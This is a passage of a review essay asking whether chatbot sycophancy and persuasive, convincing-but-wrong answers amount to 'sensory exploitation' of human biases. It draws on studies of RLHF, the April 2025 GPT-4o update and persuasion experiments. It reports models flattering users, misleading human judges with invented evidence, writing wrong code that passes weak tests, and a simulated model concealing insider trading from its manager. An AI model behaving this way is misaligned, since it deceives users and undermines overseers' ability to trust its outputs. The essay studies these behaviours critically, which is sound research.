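Suppose a chatbot agrees half the time when users state an opinion and ask it to comment. When an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one are equally good, raters pick the agreeing one 55% of the time, which is odds of 11 to 9. In a simplified version of step 4, each round of adjustment multiplies the odds that the model agrees by 11/9. After one round it agrees 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. After ten rounds the odds are (11/9)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

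If the agreeing answer is wrong, raters notice the error on easy questions and would choose a correct answer over an equally agreeable wrong one 70% of the time. The odds for the wrong but agreeable answer are then 11/9 × 3/7, or about 0.52, so it becomes rarer with each round. On hard questions, raters choose the correct answer only 52% of the time. The odds for the wrong answer are then 11/9 × 48/52, or about 1.13, so it becomes more common.

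| Rounds of adjustment | Agreeing answers, if both are equally good | Agreeing answers, if wrong and raters usually notice | Agreeing answers, if wrong and raters rarely notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% | 65% |
| 10 | 88% | under 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 98% | under 1% | 92% |

The raters in this example only slightly favour agreement, yet they produce a chatbot that almost always agrees, which none of them asked for. Their small bias decides the outcome wherever no stronger influence opposes it. The same arithmetic would apply if raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and the first column of results would then give the share of long answers. Real training has less extreme results, because developers limit how far the model can drift from its fine-tuned version and because scores reflect many features at once.

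A preference model can also acquire a bias that the raters do not have. If most opinions users state are correct, raters who care only about accuracy will mostly choose answers that agree with the user, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

### A program that learned to steer choices

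Optimising against a model of human responses predates today's chatbots. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games until it could predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary program to steer this simulated player towards a chosen goal. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

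In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice paid out. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the game. It aimed to make players favour one of the squares. The 157 players chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

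In simulations, the adversary did this by placing rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. These tactics depended on the learner. The adversary built for people achieved only 55% against a standard learning algorithm.

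Players did not necessarily lose by favouring one square, since both held the same number of rewards. In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, placing most of them later in the game, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

In a third game, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary could return any part of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once players trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between itself and the players than the first adversary or one that played at random. The same method could therefore help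 people or take advantage of them, depending on the goal.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not specify which human weaknesses the adversary should use. They suggest that the simulated player contained implicit versions of *cognitive biases*, which are systematic departures from a standard of good reasoning or choice, but they left matching the tactics to known biases for later work.

### Agreement, length and confidence

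*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

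To find out whether human ratings reward this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 rated pairs of answers from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, although raters also favoured truthful answers. The advantage in the invented example is also about 6 points.

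Researchers tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the model's preference for agreement, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The model may have been rewarding detail and polish. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

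Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them, and they were probably choosing whichever answer sounded more convincing. This matters for comparisons with receiver biases because a taste for agreement and an inability to check facts are different weaknesses, though both can lead to the same sycophantic model.

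Optimising for the preference model's scores had mixed effects on the answers. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. It was already sycophantic before then, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. The researchers did not test whether users were worse off.

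Raters similarly tend to favor long, confident answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were long or assertive. It also cites a 2023 experiment that trained a model on human preferences taken from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

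### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues asked whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. They had one small language model answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They tried two preference models for this, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A second language model wrote programs, and its score depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests.

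People then judged answers from each model before and after training, with three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

| Task and source of scores | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers judged correct, before | Wrong answers judged correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
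| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more often correct. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. The judges earned more for correct decisions, so their mistakes cost them money. When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

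However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the story experiment and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the training questions were unanswerable. The preference models received none of the story text, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full stories either. But those judges had other help.

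Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general ratings, with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and scores no longer went up while accuracy went down. The problem did not return when they restored the shortened stories, so the switch of model or another change must also have mattered. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two versions, although the programming task had a milder form of the problem.

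The original result therefore shows what happens when the score cannot depend on the truth, an extreme case of the last column in the invented example. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The condition is still realistic, since raters often have to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects with little time to check them.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

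Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they point out that it has appeared in a commercial product trained on feedback from its own users. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

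OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It also said in its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

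OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. In an A/B test, which shows the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. This result is expected if people enjoy the trait that training has strengthened, because the fault then improves the results of a test that measures how much they enjoy the answers.

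OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and included no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. The episode is good evidence that an update made a widely used model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was the cause, because the company changed several things at once.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effect on users directly. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, chosen because readers had voted that the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

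They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right, with sycophantic advice | Willingness to repair the relationship, with sycophantic advice |
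|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The tone of the reply and its label made no significant difference. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may partly explain why they discouraged apologies.

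Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would be rewarding answers that left people less inclined to make amends, though the experiments did not train a model this way. They compared sycophantic advice with critical advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use.

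### Who does the rating

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the raters had a stake in the answers, but much of the data that developers use for training comes from paid workers judging answers to someone else's question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public datasets whose raters had different roles. They used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
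|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of differing values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and about 52% in the third. Much of the agreeable answers' advantage came from cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most when a user made an unjustified moral claim, for example about a quarrel. In those cases, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

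This fits the idea that people reward agreement most when the opinion is their own. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the raters' role may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result suggests that a developer who moves from paid raters to user reactions, as OpenAI partly did in April 2025, may be training on a stronger preference for agreement.

### Training for persuasion

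Sycophancy is a side effect of training for approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and reported their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after.

In one form of training, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on average. The effect of a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which had already been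 trained extensively, gained only 0.6 points on average.

The gains do not seem to depend on a familiar cognitive bias. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, established techniques such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, providing many facts and pieces of evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

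Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. The selected replies led to only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained from training. The rest must come from which claims the model made or how it made them.

Listeners usually benefit from responding to evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Listeners probably could not check dozens of claims in a nine-minute conversation, so they were responding to the amount of apparent evidence. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The study did not measure whether people's new opinions were worse for them, which would be hard to define for political views.

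### Sycophancy before the ratings

Many accounts blame sycophancy mainly on human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, and validated the user when giving personal advice. The table gives the average score of the three models, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

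| Test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on sample answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The largest increases in sycophancy came from fine-tuning, before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. One of the models, OLMo 3, then went through a further stage in which the reward came from automatically checkable answers, and the rate at which it sided with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. People's liking for agreement cannot directly explain that increase.

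This is strong evidence against the claim that sycophancy begins with ratings, at least for these models, but it does not rule out a role for human preferences. Developers often use other AI models to write the sample answers for fine-tuning, and if those models were trained on human feedback, they could pass on its effects. The three models also learned directly from rated pairs, rather than being optimised against a score built from users' reactions, as GPT-4o was. And if a model already agrees with the user nine times out of ten, later training can increase that agreement only slightly.

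Sycophancy can also come from the instructions that developers give to an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user, even on matters of fact. The researchers picked 20 qualities that they expected to have this effect and trained a small model under rules that favoured each one, and again under rules that favoured its opposite. The model agreed when it should not have in 39.9% of answers when trained to favour the qualities and 36.9% when trained to favour their opposites, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the difference went in either direction.

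Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and a later reward signal designed to reduce sycophancy.

### How sycophantic recent models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a questionable claim, and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. On average, models failed more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2%) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%).

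Many chatbots now store information about their users and add it to each conversation. When the researchers put a paragraph describing the user just before the message, all 14 models became more sycophantic, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced sycophancy. The researchers designed the messages to provoke agreement, so a typical user would see higher or lower rates depending on what they ask.

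The differences between models are more informative than the average. The companies that made these models now routinely train models on human or AI ratings, yet some of their models almost never endorsed a false or unsupported claim in this test. A slight human preference for agreement may make trained models more likely to agree, but developers can evidently counteract most of this effect.

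## Do AI outputs tuned to human biases count as sensory exploitation?

A chatbot that has learned to agree with its users resembles a male frog that adds a chuck to his call, since each has acquired a feature that its audience likes. In the hypothetical case of a chatbot whose raters slightly favour agreement, its agreement is sensory exploitation only if people favoured agreement before the chatbot existed, the agreement spread because they favoured it, and a sender gained as a result. The first condition is easy to establish, but it is harder to say why the agreement spread, and harder still to say who the sender is.

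### An older liking for agreement

Biologists have to infer the preferences of swordtails' ancestors from living fish, but people who have never used a chatbot can still be tested directly. A researcher could collect replies that people wrote to one another before chatbots existed, such as old letters of advice, and ask readers with an opinion on the matter to choose between a reply that shares it and an equally good one that does not. Regular chatbot users would be less suitable readers because they might have acquired a taste for agreement from the product. Sharma and colleagues' raters provide weaker evidence because they compared answers written by chatbots.

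People probably pass this test. An essay from Bowdoin College cites the Greek origin of the word "sycophant" and King Lear, whose daughters dupe him with flattery, and concludes that flattery is probably universal. Two examples are too few to establish that, but they do show that flattery is much older than language models.

A receiver bias must also have arisen outside the context of the signal it favours. People's liking for agreement plausibly did, because someone who independently reaches the same opinion offers some evidence that it is right, and may be an ally. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes a similar habit of using a speaker's expressed confidence to decide how far to change one's mind. This habit serves people well with one another, but a chatbot's confident tone may have little to do with accuracy, so relying on it can mislead them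 in a way that is close to a sensory trap.

Human flatterers used people's liking for agreement long before chatbots did, but coming later does not rule out sensory exploitation, because several senders can exploit one bias. Tagawa and colleagues describe a proposal that three unrelated lineages of pitcher plants evolved dark centres, stripes and dots that attract bees. Bees may respond to such patterns because the patterns help them find nests and mates, and flowers may have evolved similar patterns because bees respond to them.

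Tagawa and colleagues also note that this research tested bees, while many pitcher plants mostly catch ants and flies. Chatbots raise the same problem because the raters who shape them are often not the people who use them, whereas the female frogs whose choices spread the chuck belong to the same population as the females who hear it. A chatbot could therefore have a feature that appeals to paid raters but bores its users. For agreement, the difference between raters' and users' preferences seems small, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats also preferred the sycophantic model.

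### Why the agreement spread

If a user asks a chatbot for a flattering birthday toast and it delights the person being toasted, the toast appeals to an existing bias, but it was not shaped by selection for toasts that pleased people. In this way it resembles Basolo's plastic swords, which attracted female platyfish but had not evolved.

The ratings did more than that in the worked example, because training on them would not have made agreement more common if the raters had been indifferent to it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws the same distinction for truth. Pre-training adjusts a model according to the probability of the next word, so it does not penalise an answer for being false or incoherent. When people rate answers for honesty, the honesty itself helps to cause the model's later behaviour. The same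 reasoning applies to agreement if it influences the ratings.

Best-of-N sampling, which Hackenburg and colleagues used to make chatbots more persuasive, is an intermediate case. Each reply was chosen for the response it was expected to get from the user, but the model did not change, so the selection was not passed on to later replies.

It is less clear whether flattery copied from human writing counts as sensory exploitation. People who flattered patrons, customers and readers often gained by it, and models learn from text that includes their writing. A model that imitates this writing acquires a feature that human responses shaped in other senders, much as a fish can acquire an ornament by interbreeding with another species. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise distinguishes imitation of data from badly specified rewards as sources of misleading behaviour.

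A single chatbot's agreement may have all these origins. In Yang and colleagues' models, some agreement arose in training stages that used no human ratings, such as training on checkable answers. A user could not tell these kinds of agreement apart, but a developer could by training one copy of a model on the original ratings and another on ratings adjusted to remove the preference for agreement. The difference in agreement between the copies would be the part that the raters' bias produced.

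Selection may also act on whole products. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition among developers determines which features become common, and that people are more likely to grow attached to AIs that are charming or funny, or that imitate sentience. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that sycophancy may become permanent if algorithms or human designers pursue engagement. A market could therefore preserve flattery that began as imitation. This would be difficult to show because products also differ in price, quality and advertising.

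Writers disagree about how far such selection resembles evolution. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. Training on ratings belongs to the first kind. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with them that AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking but thinks they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks finds the distinction between artificial and natural selection unhelpful, because developers select what competition requires rather than what they would ideally want.

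Sensory exploitation does not depend on settling this. What matters is that receivers' responses decide which variants spread, as they do when a female frog chooses a mate. Raters, however, see only the answer, not how the model arrived at it. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues warn that even controlled breeding can go wrong because judging a system by its behaviour can miss rare failures.

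### Who is the sender?

A male crab that builds a mud pillar benefits by gaining matings, but for a chatbot the beneficiary could be the model, the company that sells it, or perhaps the chatbot's personality.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, treat the model as the sender. They adapt a definition of deceptive animal signals by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, under which a signal is deceptive if:

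1. The receiver registers something, Y, from the sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Kenton and colleagues let Y, what the receiver registers from the signaller, include the withholding of a signal, because they want AI models to cooperate with people. They suggest that the benefit to the model is whatever its training optimises, such as a higher reward. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan, the chatbot praises it, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. The praise is deceptive because the click earns the model a higher reward and would be appropriate if the plan were good. Praise for a good plan is not deceptive, but the model may still give praise as often as it does because raters like agreement. A chatbot can therefore exploit a bias without deceiving anyone.

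Requiring that the model benefit from a falsehood separates deception from error. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model's objective is also easier to measure than an animal's fitness. But the model is rewarded only during training. Once a company releases it, a thumbs-up changes nothing unless the company uses it for further training. *AI Deception* avoids this problem by counting potential gains as well as actual ones, though its definition then covers almost any pleasing falsehood.

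A training score can replace reproductive success in the mathematics. In the simplest model of natural selection, two types leave different numbers of offspring, and in each generation

new odds = old odds × *w*₁/*w*₂

where the odds are the ratio of the first type to the second, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their average numbers of offspring. In a common form of training on human feedback, developers maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result is

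new odds = old odds × *e*^((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/β)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of agreeing and disagreeing answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. The equations have the same form, with a difference in scores taking the place of a ratio of offspring. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the usual way of scoring gives it an advantage of about 0.2. A model that starts at 50% agreement then ends at 55% if β is 1, and at 88% if β is 0.1.

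The resemblance has limits. Training makes a kind of answer more common, but the model leaves no offspring. Developers can also change how answers are scored, whereas nobody sets a frog's fitness. A high score does not mean that the model is better off, but reproductive success does not mean that for an animal either, since a male whose ornament gets him killed may still leave many young. The score can therefore explain why agreement spread, but it is not evidence that the model has interests.

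A model with goals would be a sender in a fuller sense. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that goals come from particular histories of learning or selection. An image classifier learns to label each picture separately, and its label has no effect on the next picture. A program that learns a video game by reinforcement learning discovers moves that are rewarded only later, so Butlin counts it as a minimal agent. A chatbot whose raters judge single answers falls between the two. It learns to choose early words that lead to a well-scored ending, but the user's next message does not affect the score. A chatbot trained on how long people keep talking could learn to flatter them early so that they stay longer.

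The company is a simpler candidate for the signaller. It is roughly like the male crab with his pillar, because it has built something that draws receivers and it profits when they come. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to win longer conversations, personal disclosures or good ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. These rewards are often worth money to the company. But flattery does not always benefit the company, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days.

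*Persona Parasitology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stranger sender, the AI persona itself. It treats personas, the characters that chatbots adopt, as replicators or parasites, and advises readers to watch which ones reproduce and ignore how nice they seem. This view might apply to a persona that persuades people to spread it, but the worked example has no such persona. In that example, the company is the best candidate for the sender, and the score explains how its chatbot acquired the feature.

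### What the agreement is for

In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described animal signals as a way for senders to manipulate receivers, who evolve to see through the manipulation. On this view a signal exists because it changes what receivers do, whether or not it conveys anything true. The chatbot's agreement fits this description, because it became common through its effect on raters.

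Many philosophers reach a similar result by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. *Learning and Selection Processes* sets out a standard version, in which earlier examples of the trait had the effect, selection favoured them for it, and these facts help explain why present examples exist. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise, although it does both.

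Some of these philosophers extend the idea to AI. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, have functions that depend on how they reduced error during training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), however, doubts that pre-training alone could give a model functions that concern the world outside text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière consider human feedback a possible source of such functions. If they are right, agreement that raters rewarded has the function of winning approval, while flattery copied from pre-training text may have no function beyond matching text.

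*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and does not depend on its training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded something else. Its internal parts also have functions if they contribute to that purpose, even if nobody knows how they work. The abstract compares them to minerals that made Roman concrete durable in seawater by a process the Romans could not have conceived of. By this standard, the chatbot malfunctions when it agrees with a false claim. But if the company deploys it to keep people talking, agreeing may serve its function.

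The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. The abstract argues for deployment functions partly because researchers who examine a model's internal states usually want to know how those states contribute to its current tasks. A claim of sensory exploitation is about how a feature arose, so it depends on the feature's history, even for someone who thinks the company's intentions determine what the chatbot is supposed to do.

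### Whether the sender has to intend anything

Some researchers reserve the word "deception" for deliberate acts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the study of language in apes, defines deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. It describes a model that traded on an insider tip in a simulation and wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit this to its manager. An intention-based account needs this kind of evidence. The worked example has none, because its chatbot could agree with everyone without representing anyone's beliefs.

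An intention-based definition also excludes most animals. According to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), this problem led many researchers to look for another definition. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, for example, requires only that one animal systematically conveys misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense. Kenton and colleagues do not require harm to the receiver, so a comforting falsehood that harms nobody is deceptive by their definition but not by his. *AI Deception* also claims not to rely on intention, but its formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief, which assumes that the model has beliefs.

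*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from animal research. The scale runs from passive deception, such as camouflage, through conditioned deception to the complex or tactical deception seen in some primates and crows. A chatbot that agrees with its users fits the conditioned level best, because it learned this behaviour through reward.

Manipulation raises the same issue. Kenton and colleagues call an AI model's output manipulative if the person's response benefits the model and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty state of mind or pressure. They do not require intent, and they acknowledge that their definition includes a joke that depends on a brief false belief. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can reasonably deny that the worked example is manipulation. It could still be sensory exploitation, which does not require intent,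 since a male water mite does not plan to be mistaken for a copepod.

### Two meanings of "bias" and of "exploit"

A cognitive bias is a departure from good reasoning, but a receiver bias need not be a mistake. Lindsay and colleagues say receiver biases can be sensory, perceptual or cognitive, inborn or learned, and adaptive, neutral or harmful. The two concepts overlap, but a crab that hides behind a mud pillar, for example, has a receiver bias and may be behaving sensibly. A user who came to overrate flattering answers only by using chatbots would have a cognitive bias, but not a pre-existing one.

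Writers can easily move between these meanings of "bias" without noticing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines cognitive biases as departures from rationality that AI can exploit, then gives the example of presenting a product in an extroverted way to an extrovert, although extroversion is a personality trait, not an error. *Supernormal Stimuli* (Mishra, 2025) discusses Tinbergen's birds, and beavers that respond more strongly to recorded water than to real streams, then turns to Daniel Kahneman's work on human judgement. These examples have something in common, but the beavers' response does not show that people reason badly.

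"Exploit" is also ambiguous, because it implies unfair advantage in everyday use but not in biology. Even biologists can confuse the two meanings. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Sensory exploitation and neural networks*, states that senders who exploit receiver biases are sending dishonest signals, although it adds that honesty can emerge if both sides evolve. The male sea lamprey's odour is a counterexample to the first claim, because it exploits an old response and has become a reliable signal.

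In discussions of AI, the confusion often comes from the idea of supernormal stimuli. In *Fasten your seatbelt*, Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) compare chatbots to the oversized eggs that birds prefer to their own, and say that people are tricked by their biology. They warn about companies that compete for intimacy as they once competed for attention. In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra (2025) calls AI companions supernormal stimuli and argues that treating their use as a matter of individual choice hides the companies' culpability. That accusation rests on the reports of deliberate design he cites, and the fact that gull chicks peck at a red rod does not strengthen it.

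The case for calling these AI outputs sensory exploitation lacks evidence that the outputs people find more attractive serve them worse. *Machine Love* (2023) simulates this kind of harm with agents that need belonging. They could visit ordinary locations or engineered ones, which appealed to them more but met the need more slowly. The agents preferred the engineered locations and did worse. The researchers built the harm into the simulation, so it shows how agents' choices can stop reflecting their needs, but not whether chatbots have this effect on people.

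Too much exaggeration can weaken a response. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with a small model whose internal activity the researchers adjusted to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate setting, and people liked the strongest setting less. The researchers compare this to the discomfort that nearly human robots can cause. It also resembles peak shift, where moderate exaggeration works best.

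These comparisons draw mostly on supernormal stimuli or on definitions of animal deception. Direct applications of sensory exploitation to AI are hard to find. Even evolutionary biologists who write about AI may use "exploit" in its everyday sense. For example, the publisher's description of the biologist Brooks's *Artificial Intimacy* (2021) refers to AI that can "learn and exploit human social needs". A social need is not a bias in either sense, and good friends also respond to social needs.

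### Which outputs fit

The conditions separate outputs that may look identical to a user.

| Output | Did people already respond this way? | Did their response make the output common? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that raters rewarded | very probably | yes | good |
| Wrong but convincing answers that raters rewarded | probably | yes | good |
| A reply picked from several for its predicted effect | probably | only for that reply | loose |
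| Flattery copied from human text | very probably | yes, through human writers | loose |
| A robot with a baby-like face | yes | designers anticipated it | loose |
| Agreement that grew during training on checkable answers | very probably | no | none |
| A flattering toast that a user requested | yes | no | none |

Among AI outputs, wrong but convincing answers come closest to a sensory trap. Detail and confidence are useful signs that a person knows the subject, but training can reproduce them in an AI without the knowledge. It is uncertain how often ordinary training does this, because the main experiment on the question had faulty data. Robot faces can use the baby schema, a set of infant features such as a high forehead and large eyes. According to *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, these features may trigger social responses in people. A designer can anticipate this effect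 and add the features in one step, whereas a male crab's signal evolved through his ancestors' success with many females.

The term "sensory exploitation" becomes useless if every response counts as a bias, including people's response to the evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots offered. It is informative only where people's response to a cue was useful because the cue was reliable, and the model produces the cue without that reliability. Changing someone's mind with a true and relevant fact is not exploitation in this sense.

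### What follows for blame

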